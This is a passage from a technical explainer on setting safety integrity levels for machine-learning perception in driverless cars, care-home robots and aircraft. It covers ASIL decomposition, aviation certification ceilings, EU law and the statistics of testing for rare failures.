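The ASIL D limit on failures per hour cannot be used directly as a limit on a detector's errors. At ten images a second, the example car's detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If the ASIL D rate applied to wrong outputs, the detector could get only one image in 3.6 trillion wrong. No detector is nearly that accurate, and none needs to be, because most errors have no dangerous effect. Nor can an error rate be converted directly into a failure rate per hour. For a detector that misses one person in a thousand, the conversion also requires knowing how many people the car encounters, how long each miss lasts, and how often the car then fails to brake.

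The usual calculation for redundant hardware also does not apply to the detector. Two independent hardware channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million, but two copies of the detector miss the same one person in 1,000. Even separately written software is not fully independent. Schildbach cites research in which teams that worked apart were likely to make the same errors.

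A hardware failure rate does not measure the errors of the model running on that hardware. Schildbach describes an electronic control unit whose safety manual gives it 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT of the ASIL D budget for other hardware. The unit's figure would still be 3 FIT if the detector running on it missed every person wearing yellow. For software, ASIL D requires a stricter development process, and whether such a process can be strict enough for a learned model is a separate question.

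### Controllability when nobody drives

The ASIL method was developed for cars with drivers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that controllability assumes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to a driverless car. The paper quotes the definition of controllability as referring to the reactions "of the driver", while NHTSA quotes it as referring to the "persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the vehicle. On NHTSA's reading, controllability still has some use without a driver. The C2 rating for false braking depends on this reading, because the people who have to react are in the cars behind.

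NHTSA chose C3 throughout for the occupants of a driverless car, because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires a backup system. It rated five hazards of a lane-keeping system across 48 driving situations, and this choice raised the required level for four of them, from ASIL B when an attentive driver supervised the system to ASIL D when the car was driverless. The fifth hazard, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, needed ASIL D in every case.

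The four hazards had already reached ASIL D in a partly automated car whose driver was not paying attention, so a distracted driver counts for no more in the rating than an absent one. NHTSA cites one study in which inattentive drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to look properly at the road again.

If nearly all hazards become C3, controllability no longer helps engineers rank them, and the car becomes more expensive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the automated driving system will rely on brakes and steering designed for a human-driven car. Engineers have to analyse these parts again because they inherit a higher ASIL than their designers planned for.

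Shinde and colleagues propose using two other kinds of evidence to make up for the absence of a driver. *Transferability* is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do before they have to commit to their own actions.

Transferability has four classes, from T0 for a seamless, fully redundant handover to T3 for no workable fallback. A company has to state the fault, the place and the conditions behind each class, and use the lower confidence limit of its measured success rate rather than the rate itself. It also compares the class it designed for with the class it achieved. For example, a car may be designed for T1, by pulling over, but achieve only T2 where parked cars block the kerb. For this gap of one class, the company must qualify its claim, test further or keep the car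 off such streets. If the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid unless the company changes the design or the permitted streets.

This is a useful way to test a fallback, but a poor reason to reduce an ASIL. Hazard analysts rate the vehicle without its internal safety mechanisms so that the ASIL can determine how good those mechanisms need to be. If they rated the car C1 because it has a fallback, the required level would drop from D to B before anyone had shown that the fallback was good enough to justify the change. Shinde and colleagues present their classes as supplementary evidence and leave the acceptance thresholds open, so they do not settle how much credit a company could claim for a fallback.

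Transferability also does little to protect a pedestrian the detector misses. A fallback starts only when a fault is detected, and the detector's output shows no sign of a fault when it misses a person. C3 is therefore the right rating for this failure, even in a car with an excellent fallback.

### The mathematics of ordinal classes

The ASIL table is a kind of risk matrix, a grid that turns classes of probability and severity into a priority. Cox's mathematical analysis of such grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

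The guide values for cars allow the same reversal. Take two invented failures and calculate the chance that each one, striking at a random moment, causes a critical injury:

| | Share of driving time | People who cannot avoid the event | Critical injury if it happens | Overall chance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 11% (E4) | 11% (C3) | 11% (S3) | 0.13% | ASIL D |
| Failure 2 | 9% (E3) | 100% (C3) | 100% (S3) | 9% | ASIL C |

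Failure 2 is almost 70 times as dangerous as Failure 1 but has the lower required integrity level. Failure 1 only just enters the top class on all three scales, while Failure 2 is at the upper end of its class on two scales and narrowly misses the top class on the third.

Cox also shows that a matrix can be worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A grid of four cells is enough to see how. Let probability *p* and severity *s* both run from 0 to 1, and call each one high above 0.5. A hazard is rated medium if one of them is high and low if neither is. Now suppose that all the hazards satisfy

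$$p + s = 0.75$$

A hazard with *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.15 is medium, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.35 is low, but its risk is higher, at 0.14. The matrix ranks every such pair of medium and low hazards on this line in the wrong order, whereas ranking them at random would be right half the time.

According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), such negative correlations are quite common. The example machines have them too, since their false stops are frequent and mostly harmless. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

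In matrices that multiply scores, the ranking can also depend on whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, reports this problem from a review of 30 papers that recommend matrices as best practice. If 5 is the worst, a hazard with severity 5 and probability 1 scores 5, and one with severity 3 and probability 2 scores 6, so the second has priority. If the scales are reversed, the first still scores 5 but the second scores 12, and the first has priority because low scores are now worse. Risk priority numbers have this weakness, but the ASIL shortcut avoids it because adding the classes gives the same order whichever way the scales run.

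Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices because a workshop can use them to produce results quickly and show complex information at a glance. He concedes that they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In a reply to Cox, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example and that it lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help raters agree, but they would not prevent the reversals, because the table wrongly ranks the two invented failures above even though their figures are exact.

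A stronger defence is that a matrix does not have to rank every risk correctly. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and clearly explaining the judgements behind the ratings. He also proposes a minimum condition, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be greater than every risk in the bottom one. The ASIL table meets it, at least for critical injuries. By the guide values, an ASIL D failure at a random moment has more than a one in 1,000 chance (10% × 10% × 10%) of causing such an injury. For a QM failure without a zero class, the chance is at most one in 1,000. Engineers can therefore trust the table to separate a missed pedestrian from a trivial fault. For neighbouring levels, they should check the figures behind the classes, especially before they use a low level to justify less work.

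### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen object that multiplying severity by probability leaves out who suffers the harm, and more accurate numbers would not answer that objection. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 people a year died before its introduction, four of them pedestrians, then ten would die afterwards, eight of them pedestrians, yet total risk would have fallen.

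They see a similar concern in real deployments. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This suggests that people who already need ambulances more often may bear more of the risk from testing a new technology. It does not show that the cars behave worse there, since the district also has some of the city's busiest emergency services. An ASIL cannot express this pattern, because engineers rate each hazard separately and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the hazards up or examine them together.

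Koopman and Widen therefore redefine *risk* as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. They define a *safety constraint* as a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on another aspect of the system, and they consider a system acceptably safe if its safety case shows that it meets all the constraints. In the example above, one constraint might be "no more than 20 deaths a year" and another "no more than four pedestrian deaths". The new technology meets the first but not the second, so it is not acceptably safe, no matter how many lives it saves overall.

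Constraints can also apply directly to behaviour. For instance, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire truck is nearby with its siren on, even if the robotaxi's software calculates no risk of a collision. Koopman and Widen consider such constraints more practical than asking a car company to analyse every effect on a city.

One reply is that the existing definitions are broad enough. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so a company could treat an unfair distribution of deaths as an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen answer that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that costs least to meet, so a standard should state its requirements plainly.

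Another reply is that total harm matters most. Robotaxi companies have promoted this view under the name *positive risk balance*, meaning that their cars should cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that a fair comparison with human drivers is difficult to make, and that people would not accept some ways of reaching a better total. They admit that a constraint of the kind they propose may reduce a system's benefits, and possibly even its net safety. In the example, keeping the limit on pedestrian deaths could mean saving ten fewer lives a year.

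Their definitions, offered as the start of a discussion, do not determine who should make that choice when stakeholders disagree. For the example car, reducing risk remains one of the constraints, so the missed pedestrian still needs ASIL D. The team would also have to check whether the people its detector misses are mostly children, wheelchair users or road workers, and set a limit for each group, because no ASIL includes such limits.

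## What machine learning may do at each severity class

A high severity class usually requires more tests, reviews and evidence, and it can also rule out learned components altogether. Aviation allows them only at level C and below. The car industry sets no such limit and lets developers argue for a learned component at any level.

### The ceiling in aviation

Aircraft software standards assume that engineers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this does not work for a neural network, because nobody can link a requirement to particular weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that never ran may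 hide a fault. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so one test image can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

The software standard DO-178C requires more code coverage as the possible failure gets worse, so developers must rely more on measures that a neural network passes trivially. Level D requires no code coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement, and levels B and A add stricter forms of coverage.

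Two standards bodies, SAE International in America and EUROCAE in Europe, have had a joint committee working on new guidance since 2019. The guideline has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, presents the seventh draft, which has two main limits:

- It covers only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before anyone installs it.
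- It covers learned components only up to DAL C. A team still starts with a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the guideline if the result is level A or B.

Level C corresponds to a "major" failure, which may distress or injure passengers. Under the draft, a learned component may therefore contribute to a failure that hurts people but not to one that could kill them. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The limit therefore reflects a lack of accepted methods and does not prove that a learned component could never be good enough.

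The guideline is also late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Below the ceiling, the draft requires a process it calls learning assurance. The team treats the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs as one unit, the machine learning constituent. It writes requirements for this unit, collects and checks the data, trains the model, and verifies the result. It must then show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as on the powerful machines that trained it. The ordinary software and hardware standards apply from that point. As with conventional software, the amount of work depends on the severity of the failure.

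### How far EASA has moved

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set a similar limit before the committee had finished. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and only in learned constituents that contain no items at level A or B. It intends to revisit these limits as methods improve.

The ceiling matters most for perception, where engineers have few alternatives to machine learning. EASA's concept paper of March 2024, a non-binding guide for early applicants, includes worked examples of a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system. A pilot who can see the runway can overrule a wrong suggestion from either system. If nobody is watching, the same error could destroy the aircraft, which would put the function in a severity class above the ceiling.

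For this reason EASA also sorts AI systems by how much control people keep. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from severity. A Level 1 display that misleads a pilot during landing may do more harm than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs.

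On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 ("notice of proposed amendment"), which cover Levels 1 and 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone operators, reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service, and that the available assurance levels run from AL2 to AL6. EASA's initial position excluded the top two severity classes. If the post is right, the proposal would exclude only the top one, which would be a real change for developers of functions at level B.

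The proposal is not yet law. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then adapt the general rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its non-binding concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to symbolic AI, Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. None of these additions raises the ceiling by itself, because they concern the kind of AI and its independence from people rather than the harm it could do.

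One idea in the paper might allow machine learning in some functions whose assurance level is now too high for it. The personal essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), on the paper's opening chapters, explains that safety engineers have always asked what happens when a system fails and have given it no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposed issue, a system that makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. A collision-warning function could then drop from level B to level C, where learned components are acceptable.

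This would help only if EASA compares the reduced level, rather than the original one, with the ceiling. There is also a good argument against the reduction. A warning system's benefit comes from the flights on which it works, but the required level exists to limit harm on the flights on which it fails, and lowering that level by one would weaken the evidence about those flights. Both accounts of EASA relaxing its position come from secondary sources, and EASA's own announcements do not mention any change at levels A and B. A developer would be wise to treat both levels as closed to machine learning until the final rules are out.

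### The FAA's trial at level D

The FAA has published no general limit on the severity class in which machine learning may be used. It prefers to learn from individual projects, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants these projects to begin with narrow functions of low criticality.

Its pathfinder is a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computation. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the aircraft burns some extra fuel or the pilot rejects the advice, so the function is at DAL D.

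Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results against the requirements. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions for a single project. The network was only a small part of a larger product, but the FAA did not relax the usual requirements for that reason.

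The project shows that a learned component can get through an existing approval process, but it provides little evidence about higher levels. DAL D does not require structural coverage, so Collins could avoid that measure, which neural networks pass trivially. A pilot also checks every recommendation before it takes effect. Cofer works for Collins, so the published account comes partly from the applicant.

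More broadly, the FAA thinks ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and then show that the model meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The criticism is reasonable for a learned component, because two teams can follow the same careful process and still produce models that fail to detect different people. But a good measurement proves little if the team chose its test data badly, so the FAA also needs evidence about the process.

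Regulators agree more readily that the model should stay fixed in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will start with learned AI. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) likewise recommends that early applications use models that don't change in service and operate within a defined operational design domain. If a model changes after approval, the tests it passed may no longer apply.

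### Why cars have no ceiling

An equivalent ceiling for cars would ban the example car, because its failure to brake for a pedestrian is S3 and requires ASIL D, and nobody has written conventional code that recognises people reliably in city traffic. A driverless car has no driver to make the most critical decisions, which an airline can leave to two pilots.

ISO 26262 does not ban learned components, but it was a poor fit for them from the start. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that the first edition's methods for individual software units assume code written by a programmer in a conventional language. For example, the standard recommends limiting the use of pointers, initialising every variable and avoiding recursion. A programmer can easily follow these rules in the few routines that do a network's arithmetic, but the rules do not apply to the weights,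 which determine whether the network recognises a person.

The standard also calls for a complete specification, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, because people carry umbrellas, push prams and crouch behind cars. Salay and colleagues suggested stating the purpose of each required method, so that developers of learned components could achieve that purpose in another way. Industry practice since then fits that suggestion fairly well.

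ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a publicly available specification, a kind of document that ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard. Under it, the developer derives requirements for a learned element from the safety of the whole vehicle and argues from evidence that the element meets them. It sets no ASIL above which a learned element is unacceptable. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 continue to apply alongside it.

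The derivation might run as follows for the example car. The braking rate and the limits in the last two steps are illustrative.

1. At the level of the vehicle, the car must stop for a person in its path. This safety goal has ASIL D.
2. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop. The planner must therefore know about the person by then.
3. The tracker takes about 0.3 s to accept a new person, and the car covers another 4 m in that time. The detector must start reporting the person at 24 m or more.
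4. The detector must therefore find every person between 25 m and the car, never miss the same person in more than two images in a row, and place them within half a metre of their true position.
5. The requirement has to hold for children, wheelchair users and road workers in yellow, so the training and test data must contain enough of each.

Each step turns a statement about people into something an engineer can check in the model. The steps also explain why a detector that loses small children beyond 10 m might be good enough for the robot but useless in the car. The example robot stops within 0.8 m, and the tracker's delay adds 0.3 m, so its detector only has to find people from about 1.1 m away.

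The weak point is in step 4, which requires the system to detect "every person". No learned detector does this, so the developer has to replace the requirement with a rate of misses and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 gives a structure for that argument but no rate for ASIL D. Aviation avoids this difficulty by not accepting the argument at the top levels, but its ceiling also excludes systems that might save lives. The car industry accepts the argument, so much depends on who examines it and how critically.

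### A simple checker around the learned function

Engineers can sometimes avoid giving the learned component a high integrity level. They let it do the difficult work and add a simple checker that can overrule it. The checker carries the high integrity level and is small enough to verify with conventional methods. Engineers often call this a doer/checker architecture.

In cars, the rule that permits it is ASIL decomposition, which allows only certain combinations of levels for the two parts.

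| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| ASIL C | C and QM, or B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM, or A and A |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

When a requirement is split between two parts, their levels always add up to the original, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so an ASIL B part of an ASIL D requirement is written B(D). If one part is the normal function and the other is a checker that guards it, ISO 26262 recommends giving the checker the higher level. A learned function can then be QM(D), with its checker at D(D). The original level still applies to the random hardware failure targets for the two parts together and to the tests that combine them.

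Each part must still be able to meet the requirement alone. The two parts must also be independent, so a failure of one must not cause the other to fail, and no single cause may disable both. A shared power supply or a shared gap in the training data violates the last condition.

A short calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that each part fails to react to one person in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001), and that a share *β* of these failures has a cause common to both. The chance that both fail is roughly

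$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta\,p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

With no common causes, this gives the same one in a million as for independent hardware. If just 5% of the failures have a common cause, the parts fail together for about one person in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. The second part still helps, but far less than it would if the failures were independent.

In the example car, the checker could use a laser scanner to detect anything solid in the next 20 m of the planned path, and brake if it finds something. It does not need to distinguish a person from a dog or a fallen branch, so its software can be simple. Even if the camera-based detector misses every road worker in yellow, the car will still stop for one standing in its lane.

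The checker can also brake unnecessarily, because a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust may reflect the laser. Preventing false braking in traffic is a separate safety goal that requires ASIL B, and the checker has to meet it too because it can trigger the brakes on its own. If the designers make it ignore light, drifting objects, it starts to need the object recognition they had hoped to leave out.

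### When the checker needs the same perception

Suppose a child stands at the kerb 15 m ahead and then runs into the road. The laser checker detects nothing in the car's path until the child is in it. Braking at 6 m/s², the car hits the child at almost 29 km/h. If it had slowed to 30 km/h beforehand, it would have stopped in a little over 8 m.

To slow down in time, the car has to recognise that the object at the kerb is a child rather than a post. A checker that slowed for every post would make the car unusable in a city, so the checker would also have to detect people, and today that takes another learned model. The team could train this model on different images from a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, but it would have to show that the two models do not miss the same people. Both could miss the same person because fog can blind several sensors at once, and a posture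 that is rare in one company's data is probably rare in another's.

The checker therefore covers one requirement, stopping for a solid object in the path. It does not cover slowing down near people who may step out, so the learned detector must still meet that requirement. A team that lowers the detector to QM because there is a checker has applied the decomposition to a requirement that the checker cannot fulfil.

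A more basic mistake is to build a checker that takes the detector's list of people as its input. Even if the checker verifies perfectly that the planned path avoids everyone on the list, it can approve a path that hits someone the detector missed. Because it depends on the detector, it protects against errors in planning but not in perception. Reviewers can find this fault by tracing each of the checker's inputs back to a sensor and noting any learned model on the way.

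The example robot is an easier case. At 1 m/s it only has to detect objects about a metre ahead, and the machinery industry already sells laser scanners that meet PL d, the level that the care home requires. If such a scanner stops the robot for any object, the learned detector can be used for other tasks, such as choosing a polite distance. However, the usual scanner covers only a single horizontal plane close to the floor, so it may miss the edge of an overbed table or an arm hanging down from a chair. Stopping can also be the wrong reaction, for example when the robot blocks a narrow exit during a fire.

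A checker is less useful on aircraft, because most of them cannot stop when it rejects the learned function's output. A pilot or a conventional autopilot then has to fly the aircraft. EASA also does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. A company that wanted a reduction for an independent checker would have to settle this with the agency early.

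In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that an AI tool that aviation companies use on the ground may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs a qualification level that matches the risk. As with these tools, a learned component needs less assurance only if the check would catch its errors.

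### What European law requires

Standards are mostly voluntary, but two EU laws set binding requirements for learned safety functions. Neither law limits what machine learning may do by severity class. They mainly address whether the learned component performs a safety function and, if so, who has to examine it.

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as the example robot. It requires an independent body to assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform safety functions, as well as any machinery with such a system built in. This applies even if the manufacturer has followed all the relevant standards. An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and space, and record data about its safety-related decisions.

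The term "self-evolving" fits a model that continues to learn in service. Whether it fits a detector that was trained once and now stays fixed is less clear. One can argue that the detector's behaviour evolved during training, or that nothing evolves in the finished product. A manufacturer should ask an assessment body about this well before January 2027, because the answer determines whether the manufacturer needs an assessment body at all.

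Whether a learned detector falls on the list also depends on the robot's architecture. If the robot relies on the detector to stop for people, the detector performs a safety function and may be on the list. If a laser scanner stops the robot and the detector is used only to plan a considerate route, the safety function contains no machine learning.

The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU's product-safety laws, if those laws require third-party assessment (Mondaq, *EU Commission Opens Public Discussion On Draft Guidelines*, 2026). The category is the same whether the worst outcome is a bruise or a death. A high-risk system needs risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records, information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps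 with what a good safety case for the example robot already contains.

According to the Council of the EU, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The AI Omnibus, an amending law from 2026, postponed them. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the new dates.

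| Law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including learned safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk uses in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI built into products such as robots and industrial machinery | 2 August 2028 |

A robot maker must therefore comply with the Machinery Regulation about a year and a half before the AI Act's product rules apply. During the Omnibus negotiations, legislators debated whether the AI Act's requirements should apply to machinery directly or through the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to check the final text as well as the date.

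The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly. Their approval stays under existing vehicle and aviation laws, and the EU is to add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the rules made under those laws. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards this in aviation. The aviation rules will probably be stricter than the Act, because they combine its general requirements with assurance levels that depend on severity.

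## Setting tests by severity

A team can test for failures that are allowed to happen often by running the machine and counting them. Getting a meaningful count of lethal failures could take longer than the product will be on sale, so the team has to build its safety case from other kinds of test.

### How many hours a claim takes

Suppose that failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for *T* hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the team needs a run so long that a machine with a rate of exactly λ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

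$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The table applies this rule to three illustrative targets. The first two equal the hardware limits for ASIL D and PL d, and the third is an invented target for good service.

| Failure | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One machine, ten hours a day | 1,000 such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
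| Car does not brake for a person | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 82,000 years | 82 years |
| Care-home robot hits a resident | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 820 years | 10 months |
| Robot stops for nobody | 10⁻² (one per 100 hours) | 300 | 30 days | 18 minutes |

A company can measure the nuisance rate directly with one robot in one month, but it cannot measure the lethal rate before release. A thousand robots could log enough hours to measure the rate of the care-home collision in under a year, but they would have to work among the residents whom the test is meant to protect.

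The rule assumes no failures during the run. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires 4.7/λ hours, and if two occur, it requires 6.3/λ. A machine also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 3/λ hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

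### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same rule to miles driven. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and much longer to support a stronger claim.

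| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if no failure occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Testing for injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles because injuries happen about 70 times as often. The middle row requires about 96 failures, regardless of the type of failure. The robot stops needlessly once per 100 hours, so observing 96 needless stops takes about 9,600 hours, which a thousand robots can complete in a day.

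Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling such cars to the public.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million in late October. One company has therefore passed the distance that looked impossible in 2016.

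It has not passed the test, because the miles included at least one death. *Data*, a report on the news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, was hit by an oncoming car, and died. The Waymo car arguably did nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to include this death because the human figure of 1.09 counts every death regardless of fault. With one death, supporting the claim takes about 435 million miles, and each further death raises that number.

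The human figure is also a national average for all roads, while the fleet operates in a few cities. Waymo adjusts its own comparisons for the streets it uses, but its most severe category, "serious injury or worse", combines deaths with serious injuries. Combining them gives enough cases to measure a rate, but the rate of deaths alone remains unknown.

Even a complete success would only show parity with human drivers. At 25 miles per hour, the 300 million hours needed for the 10⁻⁸ target equal 7.5 billion miles, which would take the fleet more than 37 years at its present pace. Waymo collected its miles largely by carrying the public, so those miles could not have supported the decision to start doing so. A company needs the methods below for that decision.

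### Scenario tests from the hazard analysis

Most driving hours contain no situation in which the detector could kill anyone. A scenario test skips them and starts with the dangerous moment. For the example car, a team might proceed as follows:

1. Take a row with a high class from the hazard analysis, such as "car keeps its speed while a person crosses" (S3).
2. List what can vary, including the person's distance, height, speed and clothing, the light, and anything that hides them.
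3. Set the pass mark from the stopping calculation. At 50 km/h, the detector must start reporting the person at 24 m or more, and the car must stop.
4. Choose common values of each variable, and add the ones that the hazard analysis picked out, such as yellow clothing or half a second behind a parked van.
5. Decide how many runs the claim needs.

The zero-failure rule also determines how many runs the team needs. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. To convert this into a failure rate per hour, it also needs to know how often such encounters happen. If the car meets one every ten hours (an invented figure), a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour allows one failure in ten million encounters, which takes about 30 million runs without a failure to show. On a test track with a run every ten minutes,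 this would take about 570 years. In a simulator that needs ten seconds per run, 1,000 computers would finish in about three and a half days.

The weakness is the list of scenarios. Burton points out that nobody can know exactly how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as city driving, so any measured failure rate is approximate. He wants test inputs that represent the domain and can also expose failures. These aims conflict because a representative sample contains few road workers in yellow, and adding many more would make it unrepresentative.

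### Simulation with importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reconciles the two aims. The team deliberately runs too many dangerous scenarios, then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for this. If scenario *x* occurs with probability *p(x)* on the road and *q(x)* in the simulator, the estimated probability of failure from *n* runs is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

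where $\mathbf{1}_f(x_i)$ equals 1 if the car failed in run *i* and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a child runs out from between parked cars in one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of those encounters, so the true failure probability is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 96 million runs to produce 96 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. If the simulator shows a running child in half its runs, 19,200 runs are enough. Weighting each failure by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 corrects for the extra running children and gives an estimate of 96 × 0.0002 / 19,200, or one in a million.

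The method has made the test 5,000 times faster, but three errors can make the estimate wrong, and more runs will not reveal two of them. One is a wrong *p(x)*: if children run out three times as often as the team assumed, the true rate is three times the estimate. Another is a difference between the simulator and the street. A detector may find simulated children more easily than real ones because they have cleaner outlines or because its developers trained it on images from the same software.

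The remaining error is to oversample the wrong danger. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary encounter in a million because somebody is wearing yellow, which doubles the true failure rate. The simulator still runs 9,600 ordinary encounters, but they have only about a 1% chance of including this failure, so the estimate will probably stay at one in a million and look precise.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have applied importance sampling to the testing of complete automated vehicles. They also cite an argument that scenario testing needs firmer statistics for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and claiming that a simulation is realistic. Testers can check realism by repeating a random selection of simulated scenarios on a test track with dummies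 and comparing the detector's results. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), on which the argument for learned components in cars is based, has a clause on virtual and physical testing.

### Near misses

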